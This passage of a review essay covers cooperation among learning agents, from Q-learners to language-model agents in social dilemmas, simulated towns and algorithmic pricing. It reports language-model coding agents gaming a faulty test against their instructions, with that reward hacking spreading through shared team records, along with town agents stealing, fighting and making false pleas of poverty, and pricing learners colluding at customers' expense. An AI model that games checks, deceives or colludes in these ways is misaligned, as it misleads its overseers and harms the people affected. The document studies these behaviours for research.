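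Suppose a game has two rounds, and half the population cooperates 90% of the time and the other half 10%. A new partner cooperates with probability 50%. A partner that has just cooperated probably belongs to the first half, and will cooperate again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A learner's first partner cooperates half the time, and the learner keeps that partner if it cooperates too. Cooperating in the first round therefore raises the learner's chance of getting help in the second by 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16.

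The number 0.16 is also the variance of the cooperation probabilities in this population, and Russell and colleagues show that the two are always equal. Cooperating costs c in each of the two rounds, so learning moves towards cooperation if

b × variance > 2c.

If everyone cooperates with the same probability, the variance is zero and a new partner is as good as the old one, so learners have no reason to keep a partner. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 1/4, so b must be more than 8c. With b = 3 and c = 1, no population is varied enough, although the condition is easier to meet when games last longer.

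The opposite rule, under which partners stay together only if both defected, works equally well over two rounds, because defectors then stay paired with other defectors. If pairs always stay together or always separate, a learner's move has no effect on whom it meets next, and the population ends up defecting.

In the model without randomness, the population never becomes fully cooperative, even under out-for-tat. As agents become more alike, the variance falls, and the reason to cooperate disappears with it. In simulations of 1,000 agents with b = 3 and c = 0.1, the population split into a group that mostly cooperated and a group that mostly defected.

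The starting variance in one of these simulations was 0.05, which gives 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, less than the required 0.2. Chance differences in the agents' experiences presumably made up the shortfall. Russell and colleagues found that when all agents started with the same 50% probability, a high enough learning rate produced enough variety for a cooperative group to form. As with Wolfe and Plotkin's fast and slow learners, differences between agents helped cooperation, but here helpers also gave up very little.

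### How much agents need to see

Knowing everyone's latest move is hard in a large group. Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) withheld most of this information from Q-learners that could choose their partners in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*. They again used payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

When agents remembered only what others had last done to them, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The share rose to just over 40% when both partners learned from each game whom to choose, rather than only the agent who had made the choice. Leung and colleagues then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game. Mutual cooperation rose above 90% among 30 agents. Among 50 agents, it was about 85% with one observer and above 90% with two.

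With one observer per game, each agent had on average two extra moves to remember per round. Agents then chose about four different partners per episode, compared with 1.5 when they had only their own experience. Agents without observers tended to stay with a partner they knew, which left them vulnerable if that partner changed its behaviour. Learners therefore need some information about how agents treat third parties, though apparently a small amount is enough.

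In these experiments nobody told the agents how to judge others, and their rewards came only from playing. They still learned to seek out cooperators and retaliate against defectors, without seeds or introspection. This is the strongest evidence among the reputation experiments that feedback alone can produce cooperation in a group. However, the result depends on a specific institution in which agents could choose whom to play, could recognise one another and could not refuse anyone who chose them.

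### Learning which rule to promote

If learners struggle to settle on a judging rule, another agent might learn to choose one for them. *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026) describes early results from such a system. A central agent watches a sample of interactions in a population of 100, then picks one of 16 judging rules for everyone to use. Its reward is the amount of cooperation that follows. Members imitate one another's strategies, which are to help everyone, help no one or help only recipients judged good. Receiving help is worth ten times what the helper gives up.

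When the central agent saw only one interaction at a time, it did about as well as picking rules at random. It generally did better with more observations, up to 1,000, and came to use different rules for different mixtures of strategies. But even then it produced less cooperation than keeping image scoring or stern judging throughout.

Pires and colleagues found that the central agent often got stuck for long periods in populations where nearly everyone defected, which gave it little varied experience to learn from. It also made no progress in populations made up mostly of unconditional cooperators and defectors, probably because neither type pays attention to reputation, so changing the rule doesn't change what they do.

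## Language-model agents as a test case

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including laws, apologies and game theory textbooks, whereas a Q-learner starts with no information about how people treat one another. People now use language models as agents that write software, trade and work in teams, so it matters whether these models learn to cooperate in the same way as simpler learners.

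A language model's conduct comes from three stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text that people wrote, and picks up their norms and their accounts of cheating without being rewarded for acting on either. In the second, developers reward the model for answers that human evaluators or automatic checks judge to be good. This stage comes closest to feedback-only learning, because rewards can overturn habits learned from text. But evaluators have their own norms, and the model learns these through their scores. The third stage is adaptation within a conversation. The model's weights no longer change, but its behaviour still depends on what it reads, which may include payoffs, instructions and examples of what others did.

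A language model is therefore not a feedback-only learner as defined earlier, although one stage of its training resembles one. Experiments can partly separate the stages. If researchers keep the payoffs fixed and change the story around them, any change in behavior comes from norms the model already had. If they keep the weights fixed and change the record of past events, the change comes from adaptation within the conversation. To measure the effect of rewards, they would have to compare the model before and after training on its own payoffs.

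### Models told to maximise their own points

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0
- a public goods game, in which three players each decide whether to pay into a pool that grows by half and is then shared equally
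- a traveller's dilemma with numbers from 2 to 5
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.

In a single round with no added mechanism, nearly all the models defected, usually every time. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time but mostly refused to contribute in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues then added one mechanism at a time. In the table, 0% is what the players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after the replicator equation increased the share of the models that earned more.

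| Mechanism | What it adds | Average result | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | The same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | A new partner each round, whose recent games are visible | 32% | Not tested |
| Reputation with a longer trail | The recent games of the partner's earlier partners as well | 23% | Not tested |
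| Mediator | A third party that players can ask to move for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | Payments between players that depend on their moves | 80% | 100% |

Contracts can support cooperation by changing the payoffs. Suppose two players in this prisoner's dilemma agree that a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2. A player who defects against a cooperator then gets 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does. A mediator can achieve nearly the same result by cooperating for both players if both ask it to act for them, and defecting for a player who asks alone.

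The models had to propose the contracts and mediators and vote on them, and most did this well. But they did not have to enforce anything, because the experimenters' software made every payment. No player had to give up points to punish another, which removes the second-order problem.

Reputation did worst, partly because a good record brought little reward. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. When the partner had defected, the models defected 80–100% of the time.

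The models also responded oddly to the expected length of the game. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma if the chance of another round is at least 50%. Tewolde and colleagues tested chances from 70% to 90%. Cooperation between repeated partners hardly changed, as we would expect from players who understood the game. Under the reputation mechanism, though, the models cooperated more when the game was likely to end sooner, which neither careful planning nor accurate learning would explain.

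These models behaved more like rational planners than like learners. They read the rules, and their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs. The improvement in the last column came from selection among the models, not from any model learning to cooperate.

### The same games with a moral story

Models behave differently when nobody tells them what to maximise. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game without giving them an explicit goal. Each game had a neutral version and three versions with a moral story.

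In one story, two companies sell a household cleaner that they advertise as environmentally safe. In a month with 88 customers, each company gets 44 if both keep their promise. A company that secretly switches to a cheaper, harmful formula gets 66 and leaves its competitor 22. If both switch, journalists notice, the market shrinks to 60 customers and each company gets 30. The other stories concern users' privacy and a contract that requires business partners to report their earnings truthfully.

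All nine models cooperated more when the game came with a story. GPT-4o's average cooperation rate rose from 20% to 68%. Cooperation in the moral versions ranged from 8% for Qwen3-235B to 76% for GPT-4o-mini. An agent that learned only from feedback would have no reason to treat the versions differently.

Some models made the moral choice even when it could bankrupt them. In half of the experiments, a company went bankrupt if its monthly earnings fell below 20. In rounds where one of its options would have taken it below this limit, GPT-4o always stayed above it in the neutral games, but did so only 54% of the time in the games with a story.

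Each model played against a partner that always cooperated and one that always defected. The table gives average cooperation across the three stories, with and without the risk of bankruptcy.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, partner cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma, partner defects | Public goods, partner cooperates | Public goods, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 54% | 97% | 94% |
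| GPT-4o | 57% | 44% | 92% | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61% | 15% | 98% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 27% | 86% | 60% |
| o3-mini | 28% | 5% | 77% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 6% | 78% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9% | 16% | 49% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 2% | 50% | 9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1% | 1% | 25% | 5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to reciprocity, cooperating far less with defectors than with cooperators in both games. GPT-4o-mini hardly distinguished between the two. In the prisoner's dilemma, Llama and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated slightly more with defectors than with cooperators, the reverse of reciprocity.

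In the public goods stories, the players' money comes back in equal shares without growing, so a contribution moves money from one player to the other and creates none. High contributions therefore show that a model will keep a promise or meet an obligation, not that it has found a profitable way to cooperate. In the contract story without bankruptcy, GPT-4o reported all its earnings every month to a partner who reported nothing. If it earned 93, it paid in 93 and got back 46.5.

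GPT-4o did not follow the rule consistently, although that result makes it look like an unconditional rule-follower. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the same story, it reported truthfully to such a partner only 7% of the time. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the prisoner's dilemma may make defection look legitimate because it lists the dishonest choice as an option and spells out the results. Norms learned in training can lead these models to act against their payoffs, but small changes in how the situation is presented can stop them from following those norms.

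### Whether reward training makes models less cooperative

The effect of reward training probably depends on what the reward measures. Backmann and colleagues cite work by Tennant and colleagues showing that moral training can make models more cooperative but also easier for selfish agents to exploit. Tennant's Q-learners with moral rewards were also easier to exploit.

Rewarding models for solving problems may instead make them less cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated less and contributed less to public goods. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1, whose developer used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, cooperated 15% of the time in the moral stories, compared with 23% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers without reasoning at length first.

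But reasoning models do not always cooperate less than other models. In the public goods version of the cleaner story, with a cooperative partner and no risk of bankruptcy, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 contributed 88%, while DeepSeek-V3 contributed 10%. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, cooperated more than several models that do not reason at length. In the single-round games of *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash defected with or without reasoning.

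These comparisons can't isolate the effect of rewards, because the models differ in other ways. The reasoning models' rewards also didn't come mainly from social dilemmas. If developers trained each model on its own payoffs in single-round dilemmas, we should expect cooperation to fall, as it usually does among simpler learners. In repeated games, the result would probably depend on the model's training partners, as it did for the small networks that Weis and colleagues trained.

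### Conduct learned from what the group accepts

Adaptation within a conversation is easier to isolate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six models. The experiments kept each model's weights fixed and changed only what the model read.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

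Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' work. The record automatically labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it failed. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of the agents cheated. A follow-up traced the higher rate to one sentence, which said that code passing the tests would be accepted. Of the agents who worked alone and were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record but not the sentence.

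In later rounds, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These teams produced their own cheats, so part of the difference might come from some problems being easier to cheat on. But planting cheats in the record also raised the cheating rate, from 44% with no accepted cheat to 96% with one and 100% with three.

The way the record labelled a cheat also affected how many agents copied it. When the record showed a cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, 68% still did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents seem to learn from a visible cheat both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and rejecting the cheat removes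 only the permission.

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating could spread without labels. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the first of two problems, cheating grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

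This contagion did not appear on the second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and never copied it, instead reporting the faulty test every time. Agents with cheating neighbours were not a random sample, so contagion may not explain the whole gap between 44% and 2%.

Learning from payoffs does not explain these results well. An agent could cheat after seeing a teammate succeed by cheating, even if it had never gained by cheating itself. In one experiment, Vaid presented the same accepted cheat either as a teammate's work or as the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it was presented as a teammate's, but only 72 of 84 repeated it when it was presented as their own. An agent that learns only from feedback would have no reason to give a teammate's success more weight than its own.

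The agents behaved more like Vinitsky and colleagues' learners, which used public records of punishment to work out what their group would punish. Here the agents learned from the public record what the group would tolerate, and most of them followed that instead of the written rule. Cheating partly fit Bicchieri's description of a norm, since agents cheated mainly when they saw others cheat or had reason to think it acceptable. But nobody punished honest agents, so the group did not enforce cheating as a norm.

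Agents were hard to dissuade from cheating once they had seen a cheat marked as accepted in the record. After a warning from an honest teammate, they cheated 20% of the time when the cheat had no label, but 82% of the time when it was labeled as accepted. The effect mostly stayed within the conversation. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

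### Towns without enforcement

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of language-model agents over a much longer period, running five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used all four. Agents could talk, trade, vote on laws, steal, punch one another and burn down buildings, and they died if they ran out of energy. Every town had the same rules against theft, violence, arson and deception.

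The table combines the paper's results with the crime counts that IFLScience quotes from the research team. The last column counts false pleas of poverty, in which an agent begged for credits while the town's accounts showed it had some.

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Confirmed false pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 3 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 7 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 4 |
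| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The agents in the Grok town all died within four days. Those in the GPT-5-mini town committed almost no crimes but failed to do what they needed to survive. In the Claude town, the agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, and committed no crimes. That town also had the most confirmed deception, although its agents survived much longer than Grok's and so had more time to deceive one another.

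Nobody in these towns faced official punishment, because reporting a crime to the police station had no effect. The Claude agents therefore refrained from crime without sanctions to teach them, which suggests that their restraint came from training. Fortune (2026) quotes the makers' view that agents "do not simply follow static rules mechanically" over long periods. That describes the Gemini and Grok towns better than the Claude town, at least for crime.

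Akkil and colleagues also argue that agents' conduct depends on their neighbours. In the all-Grok town, 4.6% of the agents' actions were crimes, compared with only 0.4% of Grok agents' actions in the mixed town. However, the mixed town had just three Grok agents, each with its own role, while the all-Grok town had ten, so the roles as well as the neighbours could explain the drop. Conduct also varied widely among the Gemini agents in the mixed town. Two of them committed 91% of the crimes listed in the paper's breakdown, while a third committed only three.

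The differences between the towns may also not reflect stable differences between models. The researchers ran each town several times and report that its general character stayed the same, but they published figures from only one run of each. They used cheaper models rather than each company's best, and they say the results should not be used to rank models. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the makers' explanation that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The Grok town fits this explanation poorly because it collapsed in four days.

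A later experiment suggests that much of the crime came from the agents' instructions. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built their own version of the town with a newer Grok model. Runs without enforcement had between 0 and 33 crimes, even with identical rules. In two later studies, one agent, Anchor, committed 90% and 86% of all crimes. Its profile, taken from the original towns, included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". The profile alone does not explain this, because Anchor ran on Gemini in the original mixed town and committed only three crimes there.

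Hyland-Wood and colleagues also introduced working sanctions. After a sanction, the offender typically committed another crime within an hour of game time. Anchor may still have been responding to its payoffs, because the researchers estimate that crime still brought a net gain on average, given how seldom victims reported it. But crime did not clearly fall when they switched off the advantages of influence, which was the main thing agents gained from violence. That change would have given a feedback-only learner less reason to attack anyone, but Anchor still had its instructions.

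## What kind of order results, and for whom

The crimes in these simulated towns plainly harmed their victims. An orderly group is harder to judge, because stable behavior isn't always cooperative, and cooperation can harm people outside the group. Two learners that always defect, for example, behave stably but never cooperate. Now suppose that in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each act of help also takes 4 from a bystander. Two players who help each other gain 2 each, and the bystander loses 8. Neither player's payoff includes that loss, so feedback-only learners behave as they would if the bystander weren't there.

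### Learners that raise prices

Competing firms are in a similar position. Each can gain by undercutting the other, but both earn more, at their customers' expense, if neither does. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether Q-learners would learn on their own not to undercut each other. Two simulated firms each chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each firm remembered both firms' last prices, had a discount factor of 0.95 and learned only from its own profits. Their exploration rate began at 100% and gradually fell toward zero.

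The paper's demand formula shows how different prices affect firms and their customers. In the table, each unit costs 1 to make, and the middle column uses the average price from a later replication. The customers' gain is consumer surplus, the amount they would have been willing to pay beyond what they paid.

| | Competitive | Learned | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.473 | 1.775 | 1.925 |
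| Potential customers who buy | 94% | 83% | 73% |
| Profit of each firm | 0.223 | 0.322 | 0.337 |
| Customers' gain | 0.715 | 0.445 | 0.327 |

At the learned price, the two firms together earn about 0.20 more than under competition, and their customers lose 0.27.

Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. The average was 85% of the way in their main experiment and between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Learners priced almost competitively when they had no memory or gave future profits little weight. This suggests that the threat of retaliation helped keep prices high.

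To check, the researchers forced one firm to cut its price for a single round. If both firms had been charging 1.78, the other firm typically responded by cutting its price to about 1.54, and in most cases prices returned to their earlier level within five to seven rounds. The firm that cut its price first lost 3–4% of its discounted profits on average, and over 95% of such cuts were unprofitable. Grim trigger never appeared, because exploration easily disrupts it.

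### Whether anything holds the prices up

By this account the firms' cooperation is stable and bad for their customers. A recent audit agrees about the customers but casts doubt on the stability. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market and then switched learning off. Prices again settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and a forced one-round cut again lost money, in 92% of pairs. Further tests gave less familiar results:

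- When the researchers forced one firm to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after a cut.
- The best possible plan against a trained partner earned 17.5% more, on average, than carrying on as before.
- When agents from different pairs met, prices fell to only 13% of the way from competitive to monopoly.
- Against a program that played grim trigger and began by cooperating, 77% of agents undercut it within four rounds and lost its cooperation for good.

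Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents had not learned to deter undercutting. As exploration faded, each pair spent nearly all its time around a few prices, and its estimates for other situations stayed poor. In nine pairs out of ten, every possible combination of prices led back to the same few, so prices recovered after any disturbance, whatever the cause. The high prices were a resting point, although in all but one pair at least one firm could have earned more by switching to a strategy that no agent tried.

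This seems to conflict with Calvano and colleagues' finding that about half their pairs reached a Nash equilibrium, with an average loss from imperfect play of only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation covered only a single departure followed by a return to the old strategy, whereas theirs allowed a firm to keep departing. Training length also explains part of the gap. In five pairs trained until their strategies stopped changing, as in the original study, the best plan gained 10.4%.

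Customers pay the same prices whichever account is right, but the audit suggests a different way to help them, by breaking up the pairs of agents. Calvano and colleagues had already matched trained agents with new partners and let them keep learning. The profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds as the new partners learned to keep prices high together.

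### Other algorithms

High prices also emerge with other settings and learning algorithms, but how high they are varies. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso let firms choose from 200 prices instead of 15 without training them for longer, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23, which is still above the competitive level. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that newer learners built on neural networks reached collusion faster than Q-learning in some runs.

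Information about the prices a learner did not charge seems to matter more. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), earlier research found that whether prices become competitive depends on whether the algorithm learns from what those other prices would have earned. A firm that can see that a lower price would have earned more this round will keep cutting its price, much as a no-regret learner comes to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Customers therefore benefit most from the design that earns the two firms the least.

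Prices can also rise among firms that ignore each other and so cannot retaliate. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies firms that estimate demand as if they had no competitors. If two such firms happen to raise their prices together, each loses few customers and concludes that customers do not mind paying more. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) cites related work that gives a condition under which such firms instead settle on competitive prices.

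### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not observe which stations used it, so they looked for stations where at least two of four measures, such as the number of daily price changes and the speed of response to rivals, changed abruptly within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted it.

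Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. The effect came from stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did, and did not rise if only some adopted. (An earlier working paper by Assad gave lower figures, 9% overall and 28% where both of two stations adopted, which later work still quotes.)

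If the software had only made stations better at judging demand, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the pattern points to weaker competition. Stations in markets where everyone had adopted the software also became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. That looks more like real punishment than the behaviour of the simulated agents, which responded to rises and cuts alike. But nobody outside the companies knows how the software works or whether neighbouring stations bought the same product. If they did, the supplier could have coordinated their prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) says the size of the threat from self-learning algorithms in other markets is still disputed.

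Competition law is hard to apply to these learners because it mostly targets agreements. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) contrasts them with David Topkins, whom American prosecutors charged in 2015 with fixing the price of posters on Amazon. He and other sellers had explicitly agreed to use a particular pricing algorithm. Customers of two Q-learners may pay just as much, even though the learners have no agreement or intent.

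### Punishment can uphold almost any rule

A group can also sustain conduct that harms all its members. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) showed how this can happen if members punish both those who break a rule and those who fail to punish rule-breakers.

Suppose a village of 20 households has a rule that each must burn some of its grain every autumn. A household loses 3 by burning its grain and 9 in punishment if it refuses. A household that punishes an offender loses 2, but one that lets an offender off is itself punished and loses 9. Each household therefore does better by burning its grain and punishing offenders. None can gain by ignoring the rule alone, even though all 20 would be better off without it.

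Neither comparison includes the rule's effect on the village. Each household would have the same incentive to comply if burning the grain prevented a plague. The folk theorem already allows two patient players to be stuck in a bad equilibrium, and here punishment keeps a whole group in one.

The result concerns rules already in force. If nobody else burned grain, a household that adopted the rule alone would lose 3 by burning its own and 38 by punishing the other 19, so it would soon learn from feedback to stop. The rule also needs occasional offenders, because without them leniency can spread, as it did under Axelrod's metanorm. Because of the second-order problem, the village must punish households that let offenders off as well as those that refuse to burn grain. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that the 1992 analysis implies that punishing offenders can spread to only a modest share of the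 population, even if punishers privately gain more than they lose by it.

In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) created a mild version of the grain-burning village in the laboratory. People in groups of four could contribute money to a common pot over 20 rounds. In an ordinary public goods game the pot grows, but here it shrank by a fifth before the group shared it equally. Someone who contributed 1 therefore lost 0.80 and gave the other three 0.20 each, so the group lost 0.20 overall.

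People contributed an average of 0.7 units per round when they could not punish one another and 3.4 when they could. Most of the punishment fell on those who gave less than their groupmates. The extra contributions alone made each person 10.8 units poorer over the experiment. In a second version, where the pot neither grew nor shrank, contributions averaged 1.6 without punishment and 5.6 with it.

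People seem to have brought this norm about sharing from situations where it helps, and punishment kept it going where it did harm. Abbink and colleagues showed the instructions to new participants and paid them for guessing which judgement the others would give most often. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate.

This also suggests a limit on "anything else", at least among people. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports that people punish others for defecting, not for being different. A useless rule that looks like cooperation may therefore be easier to uphold than an openly pointless one. Artificial agents need not share this limit. Some of Vinitsky and colleagues' groups punished agents for failing to plant a colour that was nobody's favourite, and cheating spread among Vaid's language-model agents without any punishment. *Interaction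 between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* describes a model in which harmful norms are just as likely to evolve as beneficial ones, because a norm's evolution depends on how much it burdens the individual, not on what it does for the group.

### Unequal strength

In the grain-burning village, everyone loses equally. But when some agents are stronger than others, learners can settle into a peaceful, stable order that leaves the weaker ones with nothing.

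In a game of chicken with a prize of 3 and a fighting cost of 4, the winner of a fight takes the prize and the loser bears the cost. If the stronger player wins a fight with probability p, fighting an opponent who fights back is worth 3p − 4(1 − p) to that player. Yielding is worth 0, so fighting is better when p is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. Above that threshold, the stronger player does best to fight whatever the weaker one does, and the weaker player does best to yield, so the stronger gets 3 every time and the weaker gets 0. Two equally strong players could take turns and average 1.5 each, but with a modest difference in strength, taking turns is no longer an equilibrium of the single-round game.

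Once both have learned this, no fights take place, so someone who counted only fights would think the two got on well. Werner and Davis (1997), in *Cooperation Without Memory*, found something similar in a simulation of agents with unequal fighting ability. Pure cooperation was not stable, but the agents could maintain a stable system without remembering past encounters, as long as each could judge its opponent's strength.

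How badly a learner can fare in a stable order also depends on whether it could leave for a better partner. If it cannot leave, it has to take the best it can get where it is. The weaker player would leave if another partner offered to share the prize. Similarly, a victim of extortion who averages 1.91 does better than in mutual defection, but would leave for anyone offering 2.

### Agents that look after the worst off

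Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, simulated agents in this position. Each of four agents had a garden plot it could not leave, and some plots grew more berries than others. Agents lost a little health at every step and regained some by eating a berry. They could also throw berries to agents on other plots. Each run ended when all the agents had died or 50 steps had passed.

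One group of ordinary learners received rewards for finding and eating berries, for surviving and for throwing berries to others. The second group had an additional reward based on *maximin*, the principle, defended by the philosopher John Rawls, that one should make the worst-off member as well off as possible. An agent in this group gained 0.4 if it improved the position of the worst-off agent and lost 0.4 if it could have done so but did not. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers lowered these agents' rewards for finding and eating berries from 1 to 0.8.

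The table gives averages over 2,000 runs. Well-being measures how long an agent could survive on its current health and the berries it is carrying. The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one agent has everything.

| | Ordinary learners | Learners with the maximin reward |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
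| Inequality of well-being (Gini index) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Berries eaten by the worst-off agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Length of run, in steps | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The worst-off agent's well-being was about 50% higher under the maximin reward. The combined well-being of the other three agents was also higher, at 49.0 compared with 44.3 in the group without that reward. Both groups learned to throw berries to neighbours in need, but agents with the maximin reward did so more often. The gap between the groups was smaller in another version of the game, in which tall agents could see only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground.

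These results show that ordinary learners did not reach the best available order, even for most of the better off. They are weaker evidence for maximin in particular. The researchers rewarded agents for raising the lowest well-being and then measured it, so some improvement was likely. The difference in berries eaten by the worst-off agent was not statistically significant. The ordinary learners also received a reward of 0.5 for each berry they threw to someone else, so learners rewarded only for their own survival might have left the worst-off agent even worse off.

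### Whether learners can criticise what they have learned

Woodgate and colleagues have a philosophical reason for building in a principle. If agents take their norms from the behaviour around them, they may perpetuate bad ones, because the fact that people do something does not show that they ought to. One can turn this into an argument about feedback-only learners:

1. To criticise an order is to judge that its members ought to act differently, and not just that the critic would gain if they did.
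2. No such judgement follows from facts about behaviour and payoffs alone. It also needs a premise about what matters or what people owe one another.
3. A feedback-only learner has only estimates of its own payoffs and of what others will do.
4. Therefore it cannot criticise the order it has learned.

The third premise follows from the definition of a feedback-only learner. The second is the gap between "is" and "ought", which philosophers usually trace to Hume. Some philosophers reject this gap, but even if they are right, the learner would still have to draw the moral conclusion from its facts. Its update rule can't do that because it only compares payoffs.

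The first premise is easier to dispute. An agent that learns to expect little from a poor plot has, in a sense, registered that its situation is bad, and it would move if it could. One might call that a simple form of protest, but it covers only harm to the learner itself. The pricing agents do not represent their customers' losses at all, and the stronger player in chicken has no estimate of what the weaker one loses by yielding. Those who benefit from an order, and who are often best placed to change it, are therefore the least likely to register anything wrong.

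Abbink and colleagues distinguish social norms, which exist only if some community supports them, from moral ideals, which a person can hold even if the whole community rejects them. An agent that learns only from feedback can track social norms by learning what others punish, but it has nothing that corresponds to a moral ideal.

The argument concerns the moral premises an agent holds now, not how it acquired them, so it stands even if people also learn theirs, from parents who praise and scold them. Someone who learned as a child that cruelty is wrong can still object to cruelty after it starts to benefit them.

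### Two replies

A defender could reply that learners don't need to criticise a bad rule, because they can drop it when it no longer benefits them. The laboratory groups without punishment did this. Their contributions to the shrinking pot started high and then fell, while groups that could punish kept contributing. A household in the grain-burning village would likewise stop burning its grain soon after its neighbours stopped punishing, without debating whether the custom made sense.

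But a learner drops a rule only if the rule is bad for the learner itself and the learner tries something else. The pricing agents had stopped exploring, so they never discovered plans that would have earned them 17.5% more. The weaker player in chicken is badly off, but yielding is already its best reply, so further learning will not help. And a change in payoffs can destroy a good rule as easily as a bad one.

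Someone else can change the payoffs. In the market described above, each firm earns about 0.10 more per round at the learned price than under competition. If a regulator reliably fined each firm more than that for charging the higher price, that price would become less profitable than competition, and firms that were still exploring could learn to charge less. They would then be responding to the regulator's normative judgement that high prices are bad, which they do not hold themselves.

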